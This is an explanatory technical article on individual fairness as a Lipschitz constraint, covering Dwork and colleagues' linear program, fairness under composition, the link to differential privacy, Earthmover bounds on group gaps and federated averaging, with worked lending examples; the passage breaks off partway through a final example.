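# Individual fairness as a Lipschitz constraint on predictions, from a single dataset to federated learning

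## The basic terms: scores, similarity metrics, group fairness and federated learning

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions that requires similar predictions for people who are similar for the task at hand. It is a concept in algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies how models come to discriminate and how to prevent it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which researchers usually date to its conference publication in 2012.

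Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant request mortgages of the same size and have the same income, debts and credit history. A model estimates the Black applicant's chance of repaying at 0.72 and the white applicant's at 0.78. Individual fairness rules out this gap because nothing relevant to repayment explains it.

Real systems have produced gaps of this kind. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the race and credit score on them, and asked large language models (the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots) for a lending recommendation. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to reach the same approval rate. The pattern was similar across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all since replaced by newer ones. Telling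 the models to "use no bias" closed the approval gap, but a smaller gap in interest rates remained.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a similar test on five open models from mid-2024, with 197 simulated applicants. Each model set an interest rate for every applicant twice, once as Black and once as white, and the two rates differed in 17% to 42% of the pairs, depending on the model. But Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in a racially associated name, and found no gap in approvals. They got the same result with Llama 3.1 8B, which had shown gaps in Cook and Kazinnik's test. Whether a gap appears therefore probably depends on the cue (a name or a stated race) and the task (approving a loan or setting its rate), as well as on the model.

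### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". A probabilistic classifier gives each case a score between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the probability of one class, here "will repay". The simplest way for a lender to turn scores into decisions is to set a threshold, for example by approving every applicant who scores 0.70 or above and refusing the rest.

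If the threshold for a loan is 0.7, an applicant with a score of 0.701 gets the loan and one with 0.699 does not, even though the difference of 0.002 is surely smaller than the error in either score. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would give both of them the loan but separate some other pair. When scores lie close together, any threshold with applicants on both sides will leave someone just short of it.

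Dwork and colleagues avoid this by making the decision random. Their classifier assigns each person a probability for each outcome, then draws the outcome using those probabilities. The two applicants would then have nearly equal chances of approval, 70.1% and 69.9%, though the draw could still approve one and refuse the other.

A lender may well object to deciding by lottery. The general statement of the fairness condition in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) also allows it to be applied to the score instead of the decision. The guarantee then covers only the score, and the two applicants again get different decisions once the lender applies a cutoff of 0.70.

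### Similarity metrics and the Lipschitz condition

A similarity metric, or fair metric, is a function *d* that takes two people and returns the distance between them for a given task. A small distance means that the model should treat them alike. Dwork and colleagues require only that the distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between a person and themselves. Two different people can therefore be at distance 0, unlike two different points in ordinary geometry. This matters because the two mortgage applicants who differ only in race are at distance 0.

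As a toy example, the distance between two applicants could be the difference between their credit scores divided by 550, the width of the American scale from 300 to 850. Applicants with scores of 755 and 700 are then 0.1 apart. The formula does not use race, so changing an applicant's race does not change their distance from anyone. It is hard to determine whether such a formula captures which applicants are really alike.

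The Lipschitz condition connects distances to predictions. In general it bounds how fast the output of a function may change as the input changes. Applied to scores, it requires that the gap between two people's scores be at most *L* times the distance between them:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the score of person *x*, and *L* is a constant, equal to 1 in the 2012 definition (which compares whole probability distributions over outcomes). A check takes one line:

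distance 0.1, scores 0.80 and 0.65, gap 0.15 > 0.1: condition violated.

With *L* = 2 the limit would be 0.2 and the same pair would pass. A claim that a model is "Lipschitz" therefore means little without the constant and the scale of the metric.

When the distance is 0, the value of *L* doesn't matter, because any *L* times zero is zero. So the two applicants who differ only in race must get exactly the same score.

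This condition works poorly for hard decisions. If a refusal is 0 and an approval is 1, different decisions are 1 apart, so with *L* = 1 the condition allows them only for people at a distance of at least 1. If a large pool of applicants is ordered by credit score and each is less than 1 from the next, a hard rule that satisfies the condition must give each applicant the same decision as the next, and therefore everyone the same decision. Probabilities avoid this problem because they can rise a little from each applicant to the next.

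The condition only limits differences. It never requires any, and a model that gives everybody 0.5 satisfies it.

### Sensitive attributes and group fairness

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as gender or race, that should not by itself change the prediction. Deleting it from the data is often a weak remedy, because other features carry the same information. Cook and Kazinnik repeated their test without stating race and gave the applicant's university as either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The interest rates still differed in 7% to 51% of the pairs, though the models may have reacted to religion, since nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when a name or a city was the only signal of race.

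Group fairness covers any requirement that a statistic be equal across groups, where a sensitive attribute usually defines the groups. The statistic may be an error rate, for example the share of good borrowers whom the lender wrongly refuses. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, uses the outcome alone: each outcome must be equally frequent in the groups compared. For a yes/no decision and two groups A and B, this reads

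P(yes | group A) = P(yes | group B).

If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 120 of 200 women, parity holds. In practice people allow the rates to differ somewhat. Dwork and colleagues call this parity "up to bias" ε, which for a yes/no decision means the two approval rates differ by at most ε.

A model can satisfy parity while violating individual fairness, or the reverse. Parity requires equal approval rates across groups, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Individual fairness compares people in pairs, and a single bad pair violates it, however good the average is. In Cook and Kazinnik's university test, with full financial details in the prompt, the model Mistral v0.3 quoted rates that differed by only 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) on average, yet the rates differed within 21 of the 197 pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann's null result is also about averages, taken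 within bands of credit score, so it cannot rule out gaps that cancel. Conversely, a bank that scores everyone on credit history alone gives equal scores to people with equal histories, but its approval rates will still differ if the groups' histories differ. Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with thresholds. A single threshold treats similar people alike but leaves the approval rates unequal, while a separate threshold for each group evens out the rates but treats similar people in different groups differently. Dwork and colleagues held that parity is not enough by itself, though they also worked out when the Lipschitz condition produces it.

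Experiments in this area often use *Adult* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996), a dataset of 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. Each record has 14 features, including age, sex and race, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) warned in *Retiring Adult* that this cut-off lay at the 88th percentile of income for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so almost 90% of each group fell below it. They also warned that measured fairness gaps change considerably when the cut-off moves.

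### Federated learning

Everything so far assumes that one party holds all the data. Hospitals, banks and phone users often cannot or will not pool theirs. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed an alternative that they named federated learning. The participants, or clients, keep their records and train a shared model together, while a central server coordinates them. Their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds:

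1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, that is, the list of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own records, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting each client by its number of records, and the result is the model for the next round.

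Suppose two hospitals take part, one with 900 records and one with 100. After local training, one parameter is 2.0 in the first hospital's model and 3.0 in the second's. The new shared value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. The larger hospital dominates because FedAvg is designed to achieve a low average error over all records, regardless of which hospital holds them.

If every client takes part and makes one training step on all its data, the averaged model equals the one that a single step on the pooled data would give. FedAvg instead lets clients take many steps between rounds, because communication with phones is slow and computation on them is fast by comparison. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step version.

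Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may produce a useless network, because two networks can do the same job with quite different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tried this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The second case applies to FedAvg because every round starts from a shared model.

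Even when records stay where they were collected, model updates can expose their contents. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model based on word counts, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

The two sets of 600 images were random samples from one source, but real clients' data is rarely so similar. Data is heterogeneous, or non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), when its distribution differs from client to client. If all the records were assigned to clients at random, each client's average error would equal the overall average error in expectation. With heterogeneous data, a client's error can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error, and local training then pulls the copies of the model in different directions. McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg was robust to such data in their experiments, but that now looks too optimistic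 as a general statement. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that many studies have found that non-IID data worsens the model's performance and slows its convergence.

Clients can differ in several ways. Under quantity skew, one bank may have a million borrowers and another a thousand. Under label skew, outcomes differ in frequency, so defaults may be common at one bank and almost absent at another. Under feature skew, the inputs differ. *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (2026) gives the example of handwriting, where all clients have the same letters to recognise but each writes them in its own style. Similarly, one bank may have salaried customers while another serves mostly farmers with seasonal incomes. Some researchers also use "feature skew" for cases where the relation between features and labels varies. *FedDAG*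 (2026) uses a separate term, concept shift, for clients that attach the same label to fundamentally different cases. For example, one bank may record a default after 30 days without payment and another after 90, so "default" covers different borrowers at each.

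## The 2012 definition and the linear program that enforces it

Besides the similarity metric *d*, the definition of Dwork and colleagues has four ingredients. *V* is the set of people to classify. *A* is the set of outcomes, for instance {refuse, approve} or a list of credit card offers. *M* is the randomised classifier, a map from each person *x* to a probability distribution *Mx* over the outcomes. *D* measures how far apart two such distributions are. The map is fair if, for every pair of people *x* and *y* in *V*,

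*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Treating everyone identically satisfies this condition but is useless to a lender, so the framework adds a loss function *L*(*x*, *a*), which measures how bad it is to give outcome *a* to person *x*. The task is then to find the map with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

### Who sets the metric and who sets the loss

The metric and the loss come from different parties. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. The loss comes from the vendor, their term for the business that wants people classified. Vendors with opposite aims can use the same metric. If the metric measures how similar people are in creditworthiness, one advertiser can use it to look for people with good credit and another for people with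 poor credit.

The fairness condition holds for any loss function, so nobody has to trust the vendor's motives. The framework does, however, rely on a trusted data owner to hold the data and run the classifier. The 2012 paper gives the example of an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by income, browsing and shopping habits. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit cards to show. Under the proposed scheme, the network would assign people to segments at random, subject to the fairness condition, and Capital One could influence the assignment only through its loss function. The scheme requires a metric, and the paper describes justifying the assumption that one is available as among the most challenging aspects of the framework.

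### Why the map is random

A single deterministic rule treats near-identical people differently if they fall on opposite sides of its boundary, which is why the 2012 classifier draws its outcomes at random. Choosing at random among several deterministic rules helps, but Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, proved that a finite number of rules cannot eliminate the problem when features vary continuously. Suppose the system picks one of *N* rules with equal probability and at least one of them has a boundary. Two people on opposite sides of that boundary, and close enough to it, get different decisions with probability at least about 1/*N*, which shrinks as rules are added but never reaches zero.

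How the system draws outcomes also affects how often similar people get different decisions. If the lender makes a separate draw for each of the two applicants with approval probabilities of 0.701 and 0.699, their decisions differ about 42% of the time. The lender could instead draw a single threshold between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose probability reaches it. The two decisions then differ only if the threshold lands between 0.699 and 0.701, which happens 0.2% of the time. Each applicant's chance of approval is the same under both procedures, so the 2012 condition, which compares only those chances, does not distinguish them. Wu and colleagues used a stricter condition that limits how often two similar people get different decisions, and showed that the shared threshold meets it whenever the probabilities satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

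A drawback of the shared threshold is that it correlates people's outcomes, so the total number of approvals can vary widely from one draw to the next. Any randomised system may also give the same person different answers on two occasions, which many people would call unfair in itself.

### Two distances between distributions

Dwork and colleagues considered two choices for *D*. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

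*D*tv(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|, summing over all outcomes *a*.

If one person sees three card offers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another sees them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. With only two outcomes, such as yes and no, the distance equals the difference between the two people's probabilities of a yes.

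The relative ℓ∞ distance looks at ratios and takes the worst one:

*D*∞(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value, over all outcomes *a*, of ln max{*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*), *Q*(*a*)/*P*(*a*)}.

Under this choice, the fairness condition requires that no outcome be more than *e*^*d*(*x*,*y*) times as likely for one person as for the other. For a distance of 0.1, the largest allowed factor is about 1.105.

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the metric must be scaled so that very dissimilar people are at a distance close to 1. *D*∞ has no upper bound, so two people count as similar when the distance between them is far below 1 and are almost unconstrained when it is far above 1. Dwork and colleagues thought *D*∞ was potentially the better choice for this reason.

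The two distances also differ on rare outcomes. Suppose a bank refers one customer for a fraud investigation with probability 0.1% and another with probability 5%. The total variation distance is only 0.049, but the second customer is 50 times as likely to be investigated, and *D*∞ is ln 50, or about 3.9. *D*∞ therefore suits rare outcomes with serious consequences, while total variation is easier to interpret for an ordinary yes/no decision. If one person has no chance of some outcome, fairness under *D*∞ also requires that nobody at a finite distance from that person has any chance of it. Since *D*tv is never larger than *D*∞, a map that is fair under *D*∞ is also fair under total variation with the same metric.

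### The program and a worked example

Write *μx*(*a*) for the probability that person *x* gets outcome *a*. The fairness linear program is:

- minimise the average over all *x* in *V* of Σ *μx*(*a*) *L*(*x*, *a*), summing over outcomes *a*
- subject to *D*(*μx*, *μy*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for all *x* and *y* in *V*
- with every *μx*(*a*) at least 0 and each person's probabilities adding up to 1.

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently. Both distances give linear constraints. For a yes/no decision under total variation, each pair contributes two inequalities, *px* − *py* ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) and *py* − *px* ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), where *px* is the chance that *x* gets a yes. Under *D*∞ the constraints are *μx*(*a*) ≤ *e*^*d*(*x*,*y*) *μy*(*a*), where the exponential is a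 constant because the metric is given. The program's size is polynomial in the number of people and outcomes, but it grows with the number of pairs. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

A case with three loan applicants can be solved by hand. Let the distances be *d*(*a*, *b*) = 0.1, *d*(*b*, *c*) = 0.5 and *d*(*a*, *c*) = 0.6. The lender believes that *a* will repay and that *b* and *c* will not. Refusing *a* costs 3, and approving *b* or *c* costs 1 each, so the total expected loss is

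3(1 − *pa*) + *pb* + *pc*.

(The program minimises the average, which is a third of this and has the same solution.) Without the fairness constraint the lender approves *a*, refuses the other two, and loses nothing. With the constraint under total variation, *pb* can be at most 0.1 below *pa*, and *pc* at most 0.6 below it. Therefore

loss ≥ 3(1 − *pa*) + (*pa* − 0.1) + (*pa* − 0.6) = 2.3 − *pa* ≥ 1.3,

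where the last step holds because *pa* cannot exceed 1. The probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.4 reach this bound. They also satisfy the constraint between *b* and *c*, whose chances differ by exactly the permitted 0.5, so they are optimal.

| Policy | *pa* | *pb* | *pc* | Total expected loss | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's free choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
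| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Solution of the program | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |

The fairness constraint adds 1.3 to the lender's loss, 0.9 from *b* and 0.4 from *c*. Applicant *b* adds more because the lender considers *b* a bad risk, while the metric places *b* very close to *a*. One of these two judgements must be badly wrong, but the program enforces the metric without determining which.

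The constraint can also hurt the good borrower. Suppose that refusing *a* adds 1.5 to the loss instead of 3. Raising *pa* by 0.01 then reduces the loss from *a* by 0.015. Once *pa* is above 0.6, each such step also forces *pb* and *pc* up, which adds 0.02 to the loss, so the lender stops at 0.6. The solution becomes 0.6, 0.5 and 0, with a loss of 1.1. Applicant *a*, whom the lender would have approved without the constraint, now has a 40% chance of refusal. The constraint only limits how far apart the chances can be, and the loss function determines whether *b* and *c* move up or *a* moves down.

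Changing the output distance changes the answer too. Go back to the original costs, keep the same three numbers for the metric, and use *D*∞. If *r* is *a*'s chance of refusal, then *b*'s is at most 1.105*r* and *c*'s at most 1.822*r*, so the loss is at least

3*r* + (1 − 1.105*r*) + (1 − 1.822*r*) = 2 + 0.073*r*.

This is smallest at *r* = 0, where everyone gets the loan and the lender loses 2. A regulator who publishes a metric must therefore also specify the output distance.

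### Post-processing

A later decision often depends on the classifier's outcome. A jobs platform might label programmers as low, medium or high skill, and an employer might then use the labels to decide whom to invite. Dwork and colleagues stated that such a second step preserves fairness but didn't write out the proof, which is short.

Let the second step turn outcome *a* into final decision *b* with probability *f*(*b*|*a*). Person *x* then gets decision *b* with probability Σ *f*(*b*|*a*) *Mx*(*a*), summing over *a*. For total variation:

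1. The distance between the final distributions of *x* and *y* is ½ Σ*b* |Σ*a* *f*(*b*|*a*) (*Mx*(*a*) − *My*(*a*))|.
2. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so this is at most ½ Σ*b* Σ*a* *f*(*b*|*a*) |*Mx*(*a*) − *My*(*a*)|.
3. For each *a*, the probabilities *f*(*b*|*a*) add up to 1 over all *b*. What remains is ½ Σ*a* |*Mx*(*a*) − *My*(*a*)|, which is the original distance and hence at most *d*(*x*, *y*).

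For *D*∞, multiplying both sides of *Mx*(*a*) ≤ *e*^*d*(*x*,*y*) *My*(*a*) by *f*(*b*|*a*) and summing over *a* gives the same inequality for every final decision *b*.

The theorem is about distributions over outcomes, so it does not contradict the fact that a cutoff at 0.70 ruins the fairness of a score. If the outcome is the score itself, and one applicant is certain to receive 0.701 and the other 0.699, the total variation distance between their distributions is already 1, however close the two numbers are. The proof does not cover a Lipschitz condition on the numerical scores, which is a different guarantee.

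The proof also needs the second step to depend on nothing about the person except the outcome. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example of how easily this fails. A bank uses a fair classifier to put loan applicants into bins by their chance of repaying, and shows its loan officers only the bins. The review software happens to sort applications by surname. If loans are limited, Adams and Alvarez are more likely to get one than Zhang and Zou.

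### Separately fair classifiers can be unfair together

Most of Dwork and Ilvento's results concern systems that combine several classifiers, each fair when used alone. For example, an employer and a seller of household goods both want the only ad space on a web page, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Two users are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The seller bids for the first user with probability 0.9 and for the second with probability 0.2, which is fair if the two are at least 0.7 apart as shoppers. The first user sees the job ad with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second user is therefore eight times as likely to see the job ad, even though the two are at distance 0 as job candidates.

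For any two tasks whose metrics contain some distances strictly between 0 and 1, some fair classifiers become unfair when they compete for the space, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Dwork and Ilvento also pointed to fieldwork by Lambrecht and Tucker on ads for careers in science and technology, which were meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed hard for certain demographics.

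To see how large the violations might be, Dwork and Ilvento simulated groups of 100 students who could each receive one invitation, to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch. They used the 2012 linear program to build a fair classifier for each event, then combined the two under several tie-breaking rules. For the affected events, 14% to 42% of pairs of students ended up further apart than the metric allowed. The largest violation in a group averaged between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the rule. The students were artificial, and their qualifications for the two events were independent, so these figures are weak evidence about any real system. But they suggest that loosening the condition by a few hundredths would not be enough.

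One repair works for any set of fair classifiers. The system picks a task at random, using the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. This multiplies everyone's chance at a given task by the same factor, so the gaps between people's chances can only shrink. But many people who would have received something now receive nothing. In the simulation, the repair reduced the total benefit by about half, or by about 40% after the classifiers were adjusted to accept more people.

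Classifiers that are fair individually can be unfair in combination even when they don't compete. Suppose that two students apply to the same two colleges, and that each college would admit the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01. The gap of 0.49 is as large as the metric allows. The students care about getting into at least one college, and their chances of that are 0.75 and about 0.02, a gap of 0.73. With enough applications both chances approach 1 and the gap closes again, but that would take hundreds of applications, and few people submit that many. If everyone already has at least an even chance of getting in somewhere, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance creates no violation.

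In another of their examples, the admissions office admits ten equally qualified students, and the financial aid office offers each of them a full package with the same probability. Each office treats the ten identically by its own standard, but students who can pay will attend regardless, while those who need aid will attend only if they get it.

Fixed numbers of places create another problem, because selecting one person uses up a place that another could have had. If the whole pool is known in advance, a selector can preserve fairness by shuffling it and applying a fair classifier to each person in turn until the places are full. If someone else controls the order in which people arrive, and nobody knows how many will come, no method can preserve fairness. Quotas can also make fairness impossible. Suppose a school must choose 20 students, half of them from a group of 10, and the other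 50 applicants have exactly the same spread of ability. All 10 must get in, but only one in five of the 50 can, so at least two equally able students have chances of admission that differ by at least 0.8.

Later work found ways around some of these obstacles. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, built fair mechanisms for advertising that come close to the best outcome any fair mechanism of their class can achieve, without the platform needing to know the metric. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) studied a process that selects a group and then scores its members, as when a company hires people and later promotes some of them. A selection step that is fair by itself can skew the overall result, because the scoring step considers only the people who remain. The paper proposes a selection method that stays fair under many possible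 scoring policies. These solutions apply to particular structures, so the general warning still holds, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats that anyone checking a system for bias has to examine it as a whole.

### The link to differential privacy

The fairness condition generalises differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any single record. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of *e*^ε. The fairness condition becomes this definition when *x* and *y* are databases instead of people, *D*∞ measures the distance between output distributions, and *d*(*x*, *y*) is ε times the number of records that appear in one database but not the other. Two databases that differ in one record are then at distance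 ε.

Differential privacy and individual fairness both still hold after post-processing, but they behave differently under composition. Privacy losses add up, so two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂. For fairness, each task has its own metric, so a change that is small for one task may be enormous for another. In the case of the advertisements, a permissible gap between two shoppers became a gap between two identical job candidates. Dwork and Ilvento did see one advantage for fairness, since an institution can often correct an unfair result afterwards, while nobody can take back a leaked record.

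Dwork and colleagues also borrowed the exponential mechanism from privacy research for cases where the linear program would be too large. It requires no optimisation. The outcomes are people, and the system picks a person *y* with probability proportional to *e*^(−*d*(*x*,*y*)), then treats *x* as it would treat *y*. People similar to *x* are therefore the most likely to be picked. The loss is the distance between *x* and the person picked.

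*Fairness Through Awareness* states that this map satisfies the fairness condition under *D*∞. As written, the map is only guaranteed to do so if the allowed distances are doubled. Replacing *x* with *y* changes the weight on any person by at most a factor of *e*^*d*(*x*,*y*), but the sum used to normalize the weights into probabilities can also change by up to that factor. With the weights *e*^(−*d*(*x*,*y*)/2), the map satisfies the original condition.

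### How the cost grows with dimension

The loss from using the exponential mechanism depends on the doubling dimension of the metric. A ball is the set of all people within a given distance, its radius, of someone. The doubling dimension is the smallest number *k* such that any ball can be covered by 2^*k* balls of half its radius. It is small when people differ in only a few independent ways, and grows as more are added. Dwork and colleagues proved that if *k* is bounded and no two people are too close together, the average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are.

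The constant grows at least exponentially with *k*, so the guarantee is weak when the metric depends on many independent traits. Some growth is unavoidable, because for every *k* ≥ 2 there are metrics of dimension proportional to *k* on which every map that is fair under *D*∞ has an average loss at least proportional to *k*. The 2012 work left the gap between this linear lower bound and the exponential constant as an open question.

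Dimension matters in a different way in a September 2026 result by Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues. *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* describes each person by *m* features between 0 and 1 and defines the distance between two people as the largest difference in any one feature. The goal is to take a given score, such as the most accurate prediction available, and find the Lipschitz score whose largest deviation from it is as small as possible. In each query, an algorithm proposes a score and learns the size of its largest deviation and a point where that deviation occurs.

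Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable error after *T* queries (the excess over the deviation of the best Lipschitz score) shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/*m*). Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10 times as many queries with one feature, 100 times as many with two, and 10 billion times as many with ten. This is because a Lipschitz function can rise or fall independently at points that are far enough apart, and the number of such points in an *m*-dimensional cube grows like (1/α)^*m* for a precision of α.

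The loss in the 2012 bounds comes from the fairness constraint itself and remains however long the computer runs, whereas the error that Bullins and colleagues studied comes from an unfinished search and vanishes with enough queries. Their *T* counts those queries, not people in a dataset. Both results are still reasons to prefer metrics based on a few relevant traits over metrics that compare people on everything a company knows about them.

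### People who are not on the list

The linear program assigns probabilities only to the people in *V*. Dwork and colleagues took *V* to be the actual individuals, not all possible applicants, and noted that extending a classifier from a sample to everyone is an additional challenge. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) uses a related program with the same restriction. For a finite pool of people, it computes the smallest change to an existing predictor's outputs that satisfies a given set of pairwise limits.

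Dwork and Ilvento showed that if the distances from a single newcomer to everyone in *V* are known, the system can always give the newcomer a fair probability without changing anybody else's. Their procedure starts from the probability of the newcomer's nearest neighbour and adjusts it whenever it breaks a constraint. For example, suppose a fourth applicant joins the three loan applicants with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.4, at distance 0.2 from *a*, 0.15 from *b* and 0.45 from *c*. The nearest neighbour is *b*, so the starting value is 0.9. That is 0.5 above *c*'s probability, more than the 0.45 distance between them allows, so the procedure lowers it to 0.85.

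The constraints leave only the range from 0.80 to 0.85 for the newcomer. The lender's own estimate of the newcomer has little effect, because the chances already given to *a*, *b* and *c* determine that range. Rerunning the whole program with all four people might reduce the lender's loss, but it could also change those earlier chances.

The procedure relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to a third person. The 2012 definition doesn't require the metric to satisfy this rule. Without it, a newcomer could be at distance 0.1 from both *a* and *c*, and would need a probability of at least 0.9 and at most 0.5, which is impossible.

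## When the constraint also equalises groups

The fairness linear program constrains only pairs of people, so its solution may approve one group much more often than another. Statistical parity would prevent this, and Dwork and colleagues saw some value in it. When parity holds exactly, knowing a person's outcome doesn't help anyone infer whether they belong to the protected group. But they described three cases in which a decision satisfies parity and is still unfair to individuals.

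### Three cases against statistical parity

"Fairness Through Awareness" calls one case reduced utility. An organisation looks for talented people among those who studied economics. In the general population the most talented students go into finance, but in the protected group they go into science and engineering. Because the organisation ignores group membership, it can select the same share of each group and still end up with the less talented members of the protected one.

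In the self-fulfilling prophecy, an employer picks unqualified members of the protected group, and their poor results then serve as an argument against hiring from that group again. In a variant that apparently happens in practice, auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. The Lipschitz condition prevents this if the metric is sound, because strong minority candidates are then close to strong candidates from other groups, and the employer must invite both with similar probability.

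Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show an advertisement to members of the protected group who want the product, and to the same proportion of people outside the group, choosing those who don't want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from the protected group. An advertiser looking for people with AIDS could also satisfy parity for HIV-positive people by showing them the advertisement at the same rate as everyone else, but choosing mostly those who have AIDS.

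### How large a gap the Lipschitz condition allows

If parity is a poor definition of fairness, it may still be a welcome by-product. Whether the Lipschitz condition produces it depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least average distance over which one population must be moved to turn it into the other. Let *S*(*x*) and *T*(*x*) be the shares of the two groups at point *x*, and let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the share moved from *x* to *y*. The Earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of

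Σ *h*(*x*, *y*) *d*(*x*, *y*),

where the amounts leaving each *x* add up to *S*(*x*) and the amounts arriving at each *y* add up to *T*(*y*).

Dwork and colleagues proved that this distance equals the largest gap in acceptance rates between *S* and *T* that any fair classifier can produce. The theorem assumes that *D* is total variation, that no two people are more than 1 apart, and that the metric satisfies the triangle inequality.

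For example, suppose all applicants are at one of two points, *u* and *v*, with *d*(*u*, *v*) = 0.4. Group *S* has 80% of its members at *u* and 20% at *v*, while *T* is split evenly. Turning *S* into *T* means moving 30% of its members from *u* to *v*, an average distance of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 across the whole group. A fair classifier's acceptance rates for *S* and *T* can therefore differ by at most 12 percentage points. A classifier that accepts people at *u* with probability 0.9 and people at *v* with probability 0.5 reaches this limit, accepting 82% of *S* and 70% of *T*.

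A short argument shows why the gap cannot be larger. Pair members of *S* with members of *T* according to the cheapest moving plan (probability theorists call such a pairing a coupling). Within each pair, the chances of a yes differ by at most the distance between the two people, so

P(yes | *S*) − P(yes | *T*) = Σ *h*(*x*, *y*)(*px* − *py*) ≤ Σ *h*(*x*, *y*) *d*(*x*, *y*).

The right-hand side is the Earthmover distance.

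To show that some fair classifier reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues used linear programming duality:

1. Finding the most lopsided fair classifier is itself a linear program. It chooses chances *px* between 0 and 1 to maximise Σ (*S*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)) *px*, subject to *px* − *py* ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for all pairs.
2. The upper limit of 1 is unnecessary. Adding the same amount to every *px* leaves the gap unchanged, so the lowest chance can be set to 0. The highest is then at most 1, because no distance exceeds 1.
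3. Every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual here looks for the cheapest flow that turns *S* into *T*, and the flow may pass through other people on the way. The triangle inequality means that such detours never save anything, so the optimal value is the Earthmover distance.

If every member of *S* were at distance 5 from every member of *T*, the Earthmover distance would be 5, but acceptance rates can't differ by more than 1. This is why the theorem limits distances to 1.

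The bound also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a choice of credit cards. It still holds under the relative ℓ∞ distance, but the true maximum may be lower. In the example with *u* and *v*, that maximum is about 0.059, half the figure for total variation. The 2012 paper left an exact formula for this case as an open question.

The theorem gives the largest gap between the two groups that a fair classifier can produce, so the classifier a lender chooses may have a much smaller gap. A regulator can calculate this maximum from the metric and the two populations before anyone builds a model.

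### When the groups are far apart

The same paper has an example in which the bound offers almost no protection. The protected group *S* is a tenth of the population, and *T* is the rest. The metric, which follows something like credit scores, sorts everyone into two distant clusters. Out of every 1,000 people, the low-credit cluster has 90 from *S* and 90 from *T*, and the high-credit cluster has 10 from *S* and 810 from *T*.

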